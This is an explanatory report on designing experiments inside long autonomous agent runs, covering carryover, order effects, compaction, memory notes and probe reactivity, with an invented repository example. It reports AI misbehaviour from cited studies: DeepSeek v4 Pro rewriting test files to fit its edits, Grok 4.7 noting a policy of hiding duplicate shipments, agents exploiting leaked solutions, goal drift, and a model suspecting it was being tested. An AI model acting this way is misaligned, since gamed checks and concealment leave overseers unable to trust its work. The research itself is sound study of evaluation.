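# Designing Experiments Inside Long Autonomous Agent Runs: Probe Timing, Condition Order and Carryover

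## What is a long agent run, and what can spoil an experiment inside one?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly using software tools, choosing each step based on the last result. Some agents now work for days with little supervision. Researchers can study how such an agent behaves while it works by asking it questions, planting small test tasks among its real ones, or changing its circumstances partway through and looking for a difference. These are experiments inside a run, which is one continuous execution of an agent from a clean start to its end, with no resets. The agent's behaviour on day six depends partly on what happened on days one to five, including the researchers' own questions, and this can spoil an experiment. Researchers in medicine and psychology met versions of this problem long ago, when they began trying two treatments on the same person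 in turn.

The length of the tasks that agents can handle has grown quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report on public models from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR expresses such abilities as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

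*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes three things: the ability to reason through many dependent steps, a process that stays in operation for hours or days, and an agent that keeps an identity and a memory across many tasks. METR's time horizon measures the first, not the length of a run, and an agent of modest ability can run for a month. Osmani's examples include more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in Anthropic's internal tests and Project Vend, in which a copy of Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending business for a month. For experiments, the relevant properties are how long an agent operates and how much it accumulates along the way.

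### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and returns text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. All of an agent's continuity comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, scheduled wake-ups and the text the model sees. At each step, the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far. The model returns a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a program. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. A long run can contain thousands of these calls.

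The history cannot grow forever, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Even before the window is full, the model's recall gradually becomes less accurate as text is added, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) calls "context rot".

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation history with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes this summary. It keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops redundant tool output, and then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Some harnesses only clear out old tool results, while others end the session and start a new one from a handoff file.

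All these methods require a guess about what will matter later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of its hosted service for long-running agents, calls such choices irreversible and says it is hard to know which text future steps will need. A message that an experimenter sends on Monday may still be in the window word for word on Tuesday, or be reduced to half a sentence in a summary, or be gone. The agent's own instructions can also be shortened or lost if they are in the part of the history that the harness compresses. Osmani describes goals becoming less accurate as one summary is made from another, and considers this the most common reason agents do things nobody asked for.

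Many agents also write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later. A simple example is the "Ralph loop", a short script that calls the agent repeatedly. In each round, the agent starts with an empty history, reads a task list and a progress file from disk, does one task, runs checks and appends a line about what happened. Earlier work can therefore still affect an agent after its conversation is cleared, because the notes remain. Notes can also change between being written and being read. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", which reorganises the agent's memory and corrects mistakes in it.

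Finally, according to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), an agent that runs for days spends most of its time asleep. An event or a timer wakes it, and it does some work, saves what it needs and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each of these waking periods a "run", but here they all count as parts of one run because the saved state carries over. Timers are now a standard feature. In June 2026, Anthropic's hosted service added cron schedules, which start jobs at set times, according to Tech Times's *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026).

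*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. Meanwhile, the supplier may raise the price or stop answering. Ten days of elapsed time may therefore include very few steps or very many, and conditions may change while the agent waits.

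An agent's persistent state is everything that outlasts a single step: conversation history, memory notes, files and changes made in the outside world. An experiment can affect later behaviour only through this state or through people who respond to it.

### The running example

The example used throughout is invented, including its figures. An agent maintains a code repository, the shared store of a program's source code, for ten days. People report faults and request features. The agent writes each change separately and then merges it into the main version that everybody uses. Its standing instructions contain the rule "run the tests before every merge". The tests are small programs that check whether the code still works, and the full set takes 20 minutes to run, so following the rule delays each merge.

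The researchers want to know whether pressure changes how often the agent follows this rule. In the pressure condition, the agent receives several messages a day urging it to hurry, for example because the release is late or a customer is waiting. In the calm condition, the same requests arrive without the pressure. A block is a stretch of the run under one condition. The outcome is the share of merges for which the agent first ran the full tests on the code it was about to merge. The researchers use a share because hurrying may also change the number of merges, which would affect a plain count of skipped tests.

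Researchers can measure this outcome in several ways. The most direct is to ask the working agent a question, such as "What do you do before a merge?", and record the answer. Asking takes little effort and can be done at any moment, but the agent's answer may not match what it does. A planted task comes closer to measuring what it does. The researchers request a harmless-looking change to a date format that breaks a distant part of the program in a way only the full tests reveal, and then check whether the agent ran them. Every planted task presents the same temptation to skip the full tests, which real work does not, but it also leaves a change in the repository.

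An inline probe gives the question or task to the working agent, and it stays in the agent's history with everything else. Researchers can instead use a forked probe, which means copying the agent's state, giving the question or task to the copy, and then discarding the copy. The original agent continues without having seen the probe, provided that the copy was complete and could not affect anything the original uses, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

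A passive readout measures the agent's behavior or internal state without showing it anything. The simplest kind uses logs, for example by counting the merges that followed a full test run. Compaction doesn't have to damage this record. Anthropic's hosted service, for example, keeps an append-only log of everything that happened in a session, separate from what the model currently sees. Another kind of passive readout uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Interpretability researchers use "probe" to mean a small classifier trained on activations, for instance to detect whether a model is representing a statement as false. In this report, that classifier is called an activation readout, and "probe" means a measurement made during a run.

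### Five threats to the result

Suppose an agent works under hurrying messages for two days. The messages then stop, but on day three the agent still skips tests, and its notes contain the line "small changes: full tests optional". This is **carryover**, the effect of an earlier condition or probe on later behaviour. Because the hurrying still affects the calm block that begins on day three, comparing the two blocks will understate what hurrying did. Osmani describes a similar problem that occurs in practice, "memory drift", in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual interactions and then applies it broadly.

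A **period effect** is a change caused by how far the run has progressed, regardless of the condition. For example, the full tests take 20 minutes on day one but 50 on day nine because the repository has grown, so the agent skips them more often with or without pressure. If the researchers put all the calm days first and all the hurried days last, they will attribute the extra skipping to the messages when the slower tests caused it.

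An **order effect** is a difference in results caused by the sequence of conditions or probes. For example, one agent might test 95% of its merges during five calm days, then 90% during the hurried days that follow, because by then its notes are full of reminders to test. Another agent might start with the hurried days, test 65% of its merges, and recover to 90% once the pressure ends. Hurrying appears to reduce testing by 5 percentage points in the first sequence and 25 in the second. Carryover is often the cause, as it is here, but period effects can produce the same pattern. A researcher who uses only one sequence cannot detect either.

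**Reactivity** is a change in behaviour caused by being measured. Suppose a researcher asks the agent every morning whether it is following the rule to test every merge. The question puts the rule back among the most recent text in the agent's context window, so the agent tests every merge for the next few hours, and its answer of "yes" becomes true because of the question. The size of such effects in real agents has to be measured, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every kind of probe.

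The fifth threat is **aliasing**, which comes from timing alone. A fast cycle appears as a slow one, or as a constant shift, because it is sampled too rarely at regular times. Suppose an agent grows careless as its context window fills, and the harness compacts the history every six hours. Probes run every six hours, always just after compaction, would record only careful behaviour. Probes at a slightly different interval would make the same cycle look like a slow drift over days. Behaviour can vary with how full the window is: Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this under the same harness, so a schedule that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

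### Three estimands

Whether these threats spoil an experiment can depend on the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, which statisticians call its estimand. "What does hurrying do to testing?" is at least three questions, and a carryover that ruins the answer to one may be a legitimate part of the answer to another.

An experiment could estimate the condition's immediate effect over the next few hours. For a run at a given moment with a given past, this effect compares the share of merges that are tested over the next six hours if hurrying messages start now with the share if they do not. The moment and the past are part of the definition because the same message may have a larger effect on day one than on day eight. A manager deciding whether to send one urgent request on a Friday afternoon needs to know this effect.

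The effect of applying the condition for the whole run is separate, and is measured by comparing the ten-day share in a run with hurrying messages throughout to the ten-day share in a run without any. It includes all the consequences of the pressure, such as the notes the agent writes, the faults it misses and the time it spends repairing them. This effect matters to a company whose staff always write to the agent in this tone.

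Another question is how an agent behaves in a run that nobody probes. Most agents in ordinary use do not get a daily question about their rules, so their owners want to know what share of merges are tested, and how hurrying affects that share, when there is no measurement the agent could notice. Passive readouts from unprobed runs can supply that figure, but inline probes alone cannot, however many there are.

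The three can differ even in direction. In an invented example, the repository agent is run many times. Half the runs get hurrying messages throughout and half get none, and half of each group also get the morning question about the testing rule. The averages are as follows.

| Share of merges tested | First six hours | All ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Probed, hurried | 75% | 91% |
| Probed, calm | 90% | 86% |
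| Unprobed, hurried | 72% | 62% |
| Unprobed, calm | 88% | 81% |

In the probed runs, hurrying the agent lowers testing by 15 points over the first six hours but raises it by 5 points over ten days. The reversal begins when the hurried agent's untested merges break the main version on day two, and the repair takes it most of an afternoon. The next morning, the agent gets the question about the rule, goes back through its merges, traces the fault to the missing tests, and writes in its notes that no change goes in without them. From then on it tests nearly everything. The calm agent never has such an accident, and it tests a little less as the tests get slower.

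In the unprobed runs, the same accident happens, but no question follows it. The agent repairs the fault and falls behind. Under further pressure, it skips more tests to catch up. Over ten days, the agent loses 19 points by hurrying.

Three careful teams could therefore report minus 15, plus 5 and minus 19 for the effect of the same messages on the same agent, without any of them making a measurement error. It would be a mistake, though, to use the plus 5 to justify hurrying an agent that nobody questions in the morning. Different estimands also need different experiments. Switching the messages on and off within a run can reveal their immediate effect if carryover is under control, but it cannot show what ten unbroken days of pressure would have done, because the pressure was interrupted.

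## How does a run's past change what the agent does later?

After the messages hurrying the agent stop, what they left in its persistent state can still influence later merges. That influence can fade, stop abruptly or last until the run ends, depending on whether what they left is in the conversation history, a summary, a note, a saved script or the agent's surroundings.

### The same tasks with and without a past

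*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of a session's past by giving agents the same tasks in fresh and persistent sessions. Each task in a fresh session began with an empty conversation and no leftover files, while agents in persistent sessions kept their conversation and files as they worked through a sequence of tasks. The graders were also identical, so results on each task can be compared directly between the two kinds of session.

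The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 places the agent in a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The agent must find information in Search tasks and change something in Execution tasks, and a session held up to 20 of these tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent must resolve issues from public code repositories, with up to 40 issues from one repository in a session. The team ran each GAIA2 sequence five times and each SWE-Bench Pro sequence three times, with three models.

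| Model and tasks | Mean success, fresh → persistent | Solved in every run, fresh → persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Search | 87.6% → 86.2% | 70.0% → 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Execution | 83.2% → 80.2% | 67.4% → 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0% → 50.2% | 44.0% → 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Search | 90.2% → 92.1% | 76.2% → 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Execution | 70.9% → 68.2% | 47.4% → 33.7% |
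| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8% → 53.6% | 44.5% → 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, Search | 81.3% → 76.0% | 58.8% → 42.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, Execution | 70.1% → 63.8% | 38.9% → 30.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4% → 44.3% | 41.2% → 30.5% |

Mean success clearly falls only for DeepSeek v4 Pro, which loses 5.9 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for Opus 4.6 and 0.3 for GPT-5.4. Every change for those last two models is within the margin of error. But the share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in eight of the nine pairs of model and task set.

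The two measures can diverge in this way because a mean doesn't show how success is spread over tasks. Suppose an agent always solves one task and never solves another. Its mean success is 50%, and it solves half of its tasks three times out of three. If it instead has an even chance on both tasks, the mean is still 50%, but the chance of solving a given task three times out of three is only one in eight. A persistent session seems to move agents toward the second case, probably because three attempts at the fifteenth task of a sequence start from three different histories, whereas three fresh attempts start from the same text.

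One of the eight falls in all-run success is doubtful. Froger and colleagues report that in persistent sessions GPT-5.4 solved 60.2% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks at least once and 36.9% all three times. With those figures, its mean success could be at most 52.4%, but they report 53.6%. If the mean is right, all-run success fell by at most about 4 points, not 7.6. This discrepancy doesn't affect the other seven falls, but the all-run figures also lack error margins.

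Behaviour changed much more than success did. In persistent sessions, all three models wrote 20 to 60% fewer output tokens. On GAIA2 the drop began at the second task, long before the context window was full, so one finished task was enough to change how the agent worked. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models looked at 24 to 32% fewer files and began editing sooner. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this saved work and was mostly harmless, since they had already seen the repository. DeepSeek v4 Pro, however, made broad edits early and then changed existing test files to match them, 542 times compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

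In the running example, the repository agent would probably read less code on day five than on day one, whether or not anyone hurried it. Testing may be less affected. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro each spent roughly two turns per task on testing in both arrangements, calculated from the published turn counts.

The size of the effect also depends on training. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model from Meta, lost 20.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro in persistent sessions. After Froger and colleagues trained it in such sessions, using only smartphone tasks, it lost 6.0 points. An estimate of carryover from one model therefore does not reliably predict carryover in its next version. Froger and colleagues also kept the tasks in one fixed order, so their results cannot show order effects, and they did not separate the channels.

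### Conversation history

The history that the model rereads at every step includes its own earlier actions, which can serve as examples to imitate.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) studied how a run's past affects goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Their agent managed an investment fund in a simulation where each step was one quarter. Its lasting goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to the lasting goal without a reminder. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 steps, and scored the ten steps after it.

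They compared those ten steps with a baseline run in which the agent had pursued low emissions from the start. Drift through action is the share of the available budget that the baseline agent put into low-emission stocks, minus the share that the test agent put into them. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the share of the test agent's final portfolio still in profit-phase stocks, minus the same share in the baseline. For both scores, a negative difference counts as zero.

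All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, showed only a little drift through inaction.

Arike and colleagues then asked whether the drift came from the distance from the original instructions or from the content in between. When they replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations they found were not statistically significant.

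If they are right, forty untested merges in the repository agent's history serve as examples of merging without tests. Each tested merge after the pressure ends adds an example of merging with tests, so carryover should fade as these accumulate. It would not fade over a weekend when the agent is idle, because the agent adds no new examples.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund simulation with profit as the lasting goal and pressure from news and emails to lower emissions. Every model they tested except GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal for 30 steps. They then had the newer models continue from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified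 the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder variant with a 32-step first phase.

All of these models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have led to a different ranking. In a second simulation, where the agent ranked hospital emergency patients, most models recovered well from an inherited history. Still, the experiment shows that testing an agent's response to pressure on day one may not predict what it does on day six, because a model can resist the pressure and still follow a history that contains the results of giving in.

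Menon and colleagues also ran an agent for 15 steps under one goal, then rewrote its instructions to require the opposite while leaving the history unchanged. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. For those two models, changing the condition in the instructions had little effect because the history still reflected the old one.

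### Errors that outlast their cause

A run's past can still affect the agent after the harness removes the old messages, so the message history is not the only channel. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early test of long runs, shows how this can happen. It gave agents 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and pay 2 dollars a day. Each step was easy, but a run could contain 2,000 messages. Each model did five runs.

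Every model had runs that broke down, usually in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent acted as if the goods had already arrived. It tried to stock the machine and failed, because the goods came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its shortest run, declared the business closed, discovered that it was still being charged the daily fee, and reported this to the FBI as a crime. It then refused to do anything further. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily demands for goods that had already arrived, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

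The agents in these runs saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, so the email that started the trouble would eventually have dropped out of context. The mistake stayed in context because the agent kept restating it. This kind of carryover doesn't fade, since every message renews it, and in Haiku's case it grew.

A full context window does not explain the failures. Across nine models, the average day sales stopped was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the average day the window filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled. Backlund and Petersson also found that agents with larger memories did worse.

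Agents rarely recovered, but it was possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that its business had failed. It did not recover for more than 800 messages, until it noticed the date on an old delivery email and realised that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then began selling again.

Current models rarely collapse like this. In the successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, and the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline. GPT-6 Astra finishes with 15,515 dollars on average. The new version has dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, but also better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about 63,000 dollars a year, so an agent can work steadily and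 still miss most of the possible earnings.

A steady run can also contain a persistent error or suspicion. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth at running a vending machine for a year. It suspected all year that it was in a test, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A single measurement late in that run would have recorded cautious buying but not shown that the caution had been there from the start.

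### Compaction summaries

Compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, can end an effect at an identifiable moment, but it may also preserve the effect in shorter form. Froger and colleagues could observe this on SWE-Bench Pro, where the harness compacted the history a median of seven times per repository in the GPT-5.4 runs they traced. They compared the two tasks before each summary with the two after it, measuring effort as a percentage of what the same task took in a fresh session.

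Output rose from 50% to 60% for Opus 4.6, from 78% to 94% for GPT-5.4, and from 29% to 46% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Success rates didn't change measurably. A summary therefore removed most of the past's effect on GPT-5.4's effort, but only a fifth to a quarter of it for the other two models. It is unclear from the study whether the remaining effect came through the summary itself, the recent messages that the harness kept, or files.

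Neither a very large context window nor a very small one gives researchers an agent without a past. When Froger and colleagues used a window of a million tokens, which nearly eliminated compaction, every model's success fell below its fresh-session level, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. A window of 32,000 tokens lowered success on GAIA2 by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions.

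Compaction also complicates experiments because its timing can depend on the condition. Hurrying messages add text, and a hurried agent may finish more merges per hour, so its context window could fill sooner than a calm agent's. The two conditions would then differ both in pressure and in when the harness cleared the history. If a summary keeps the line "user prioritises speed", that line also works as a standing instruction from then on.

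### Notes and scripts

Unlike a message, a note doesn't fade, because the agent reads the same words on day nine as on day three. It stops affecting the agent only if someone edits or deletes it, or if the agent stops opening the file. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote a policy of hiding them into its notes, which turned a choice in one situation into a rule for later ones.

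Notes that an agent never rereads have little effect on what it does later. In the original vending test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily reports and never retrieved any of them. Researchers who find a line in the repository agent's notes about skipping tests should therefore check the logs for when the agent last opened that file.

Saved scripts are harder to notice. On GAIA2, agents wrote small programs to process their data without being prompted, and reused them in later tasks. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so it works for an address book of 120 people but leaves some out, without warning, when there are 140. Carryover through a script can therefore be absent for days and then appear when the work changes.

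Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 task runs in persistent sessions that used scripts of this type. Runs with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that checked whether they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational and mixes models and tasks. Agents that write careful scripts may also do better for other reasons, so the 9.5-point gap does not isolate the effect of the fixed limit.

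In the running example, the agent might respond to pressure on day two by writing a merge script that runs only the quick tests. On day four, with the pressure gone, it still uses the script because that's how it merges now. If someone asks whether it runs the tests before merging, it may sincerely answer yes.

Clearing the history more often would not prevent this and might encourage it. When Froger and colleagues shrank the context window to 32,000 tokens, agents made a larger share of their tool calls through such programs, up to 24% for GPT-5.4 in persistent sessions. Because they had less room for conversation, the agents put more of their work in files, which last longer than the conversation history.

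### Changes outside the agent

Changing an agent's instructions back doesn't undo the changes in its surroundings. *AutoVend* (2026), another test with vending machines, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. Past decisions also had lasting effects in the fund experiments. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, because agents bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the wrong old ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases showed almost no drift, but its unsold holdings grew with the length of the profit phase. Most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested did the same after inheriting a 32-step history.

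These agents would appear to have recovered if a researcher looked only at their purchases, but not if the researcher looked at their portfolios. The choice of measure matters in the same way for the repository agent. After the pressure ends, it may test every new merge while the untested code from the hurried days stays in the main version and keeps causing faults. A researcher would then find no carryover in the share of merges tested but a lot in the number of faults.

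The scoring formula can also make a temporary effect look lasting. Arike and colleagues scored purchases cumulatively over the test phase, so early mistakes stayed in the total. Menon and colleagues scored the current state, and that score returns to zero if the agent fully recovers. For carryover, a running ten-day average of tested merges would have the same problem as the cumulative score, and a daily count would avoid it.

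Researchers can undo some changes. For SWE-Bench Pro, Froger and colleagues restored the repository to the correct starting version before every task. On the simulated phone, they wanted changes from Execution tasks to remain, so they looked for sequences in which properly completing one task would never make a later one impossible. Only 95 of the 160 tasks fit into such sequences, and they dropped the other 65.

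Other changes can't be undone, such as a sent email, or are hard to undo, such as a merge that colleagues have built on. It is just as hard to make an agent forget one thing it has learned. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a configuration mistake left the correct solutions in the repository's hidden history. The agents found them during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery. Fixing the configuration during a persistent run would close the loophole, but the agent's history and notes would still describe how to look for others.

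### Why waiting may remove nothing

Leaving an agent idle for a day between two conditions may remove none of the carryover from the first, because the agent resumes with the same history, notes and files. Waiting works better for medical researchers who try two drugs on one patient, because the body clears a drug at a roughly known rate. If half of it disappears every six hours, about 3% is left after 30. During an agent's pause, its circumstances can also change as suppliers reply and colleagues add code, and the harness may reorganise the agent's notes on a timer.

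A useful measure for the running example is the shortfall in testing, which is the share of merges the agent would test now if its past had been calm, minus the share it tests now after a hurried past. The agent is under no pressure now in either case. The shortfall could develop in at least three ways. The figures are invented.

With **geometric decay**, the shortfall starts at 20 percentage points and shrinks by 5% with each merge, so after k merges it is 20 × 0.95ᵏ points. It halves about every 13 or 14 merges. We would expect this pattern if new examples gradually replace old ones in the history.

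With a **step at compaction**, the shortfall stays at 20 points for 11 merges. The harness then compacts the history, and the shortfall drops to 4 points because the summary retains only a trace of the pressure.

With a **permanent shift**, the shortfall is 13 points at every merge because the agent saved a note or script that it still uses.

| Shortfall in points | 1st merge | 11th | 12th | 21st | 61st | Average of first 20 |
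|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric decay | 20 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 12.8 |
| Step at compaction | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12.8 |
| Permanent shift | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Researchers who average the first 20 calm merges would find a shortfall of about 13 points in all three cases and could not tell them apart. Over the next 20 merges, the average shortfall is 4.6 points under geometric decay, 4 under a step and 13 under a permanent shift. Discarding the early merges therefore removes most of the bias in the first two cases and none in the third. The step depends on a compaction rather than on elapsed work, so making a calm block slightly longer doesn't help if it still ends before the compaction. Researchers need logs of merges, compactions and file reads to know which case applies, and elapsed hours are a poor substitute.

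Real runs will mix these curves, and an average over many runs can hide them. An average permanent drop of 13 points might mean that every agent tests somewhat less, or that four runs in five recover completely while the fifth goes wrong as the early vending agents did and permanently loses 65 points. Changing the wording of a saved note might fix the first problem. The second requires finding out what happened in the run that failed, and a study with only two or three runs could easily miss such a failure.

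## Does asking the agent something change its later behaviour?

Like any other message, an inline probe can affect the agent's later behaviour through the run's history, notes and files. For example, the morning question about the testing rule could change what the repository agent does later in at least five ways.

Whatever the question is about, it and its answer add text to the history. This brings the next compaction slightly closer and pushes older material further back in the context window.

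The question also reminds the agent of the rule, and the strength of the reminder may depend on the kind of rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that as the context grows, agents keep performing required actions but increasingly break prohibitions. This is possibly because each required action leaves an example in the history for the agent to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves none, but the experiment could not isolate that explanation. If it is right, the morning question may affect a hurried agent that has stopped testing more than an agent that tests every merge, since the latter keeps adding reminders to its own history.

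Once an answer such as "yes, I always run the tests" is in the history, the agent may treat it as a commitment and act in line with it. If the agent also copies the answer into its notes, the commitment can last for the whole run.

A probe also interrupts work. If it arrives after the agent has finished an edit but before it has started the tests, the agent may answer and then merge without testing. The interruption could therefore make testing less likely while the reminder makes it more likely, and two large effects might cancel out to an overall effect of zero.

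Finally, the probe may **reveal a test**. An agent that concludes somebody is evaluating it may behave differently for the rest of the run.

### What a question does at once

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured how a question changes a model's activations at the moment it begins to answer. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built activation readouts for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To build the wellbeing readout, for example, they told a model to answer neutral questions first happily and then sadly, and used the difference between the average activations as the scale.

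After each of the model's replies, the researchers added a question, such as how happy it was right now from 0 to 9, and told it to output only the number. They took a readout at the token where the answer began and compared it with the same readout at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, when the user had continued the conversation instead. The median difference was 3.1 times the readout's standard deviation.

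A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentions no internal state, moved the readouts by the same 3.1 standard deviations. The other questions moved them by about as much, and on average every question shifted the readouts towards less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive. Thinking about happiness therefore can't explain the shift. The answer format might, because every question required a single digit, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the readout at that point may mix the state with the rating the model is about to give.

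The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Across all models and states, the readout before the question explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, while the readout after it explained 8.4%.

This experiment shows an immediate shift, but it can't show a lasting effect because Martorell and Bianchi removed each question and answer before the conversation continued. Researchers should therefore take activation readouts from the repository agent before an inline question, since a readout taken just afterwards may not describe the agent's ordinary working state. They also can't treat asking a neutral question as equivalent to asking no question.

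### When the answer stays in the conversation

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested a situation closer to an agent run. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they intended to behave, then a task that measured the behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. The researchers never told the models to be consistent. They repeated the experiment under 54 combinations of settings per model and calculated how well stated intentions predicted behaviour.

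For sycophancy, measured with a task based on Asch's group conformity experiments, the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour was +0.47 when both were in the same conversation and −0.07 when they were in separate ones. The questionnaire answers were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of +0.59), but the behaviour was unrelated (−0.02), so having the questionnaire in context had changed what the models did.

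Other behaviours were less sensitive. In a test of implicit bias, behaviour with and without the questionnaire correlated at +0.98. In a test of honesty, the correlation between attitude and behaviour fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. Reactivity thus depends on the behaviour, so researchers can't assume that a result for one behaviour holds for another. Testing before a merge is probably sensitive too if a few messages urging the agent to hurry are enough to change it.

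These correlations show that the questionnaire changed how behaviour varied across settings, but not whether it made models more or less sycophantic on average. The questionnaire also described particular policies, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, so the models may have followed the wording of the questions, their own answers, or both.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's recorded answers affect its later ones. They asked models to rate how well 120 personality statements described them, keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation. The models normally chose the neutral option only two or three times. The researchers then replaced every earlier answer in the history with the neutral option. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo now chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1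 8B switched to it completely. The questions hadn't changed, so the recorded answers must have caused the shift.

This copying can also make repeated probes look more reliable than they are. Sandhan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on the same statements with the response options in three arrangements. The model gave the same answer in all three for 45% of the statements when it saw each statement alone, and for 91% when it could see its earlier answers. If the repository agent says "yes" on ten mornings in a row, the last nine answers may provide little evidence beyond the first.

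The order of questions can matter too, as it does for people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half got the questions in reverse order. Of those asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was, compared with 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but only 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

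Kang tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18 pairs of yes-or-no questions and similar two-way choices. For each order, he placed each possible first answer in the conversation, recorded the model's probabilities for the second answer, and weighted the results by how likely each first answer was. In 14 of the 18 pairs, reversing the order shifted the probabilities of the two answers by a combined 30 percentage points or more. In the other four, the combined shift was below 3 points. For one question, the probability of "yes" was 99 points higher when the question came second.

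In human surveys, the two answers are usually about as likely to disagree whichever question comes first, even when the order changes the answers themselves. This regularity, the "QQ equality" in Kang's title, held approximately across 72 datasets. Qwen3-4B's answers violated it in 13 of the 18 pairs, so researchers can't assume that order effects in models follow the human pattern.

Both results need caution. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model was more than 99% certain of its answer in most of Kang's measurements, so a small influence could flip its answer from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no. Thirteen pairs labelled the answers A and B, and in eight of these, swapping the letters substantially changed the order measures. Some of the apparent effect of question order may therefore come from the labels.

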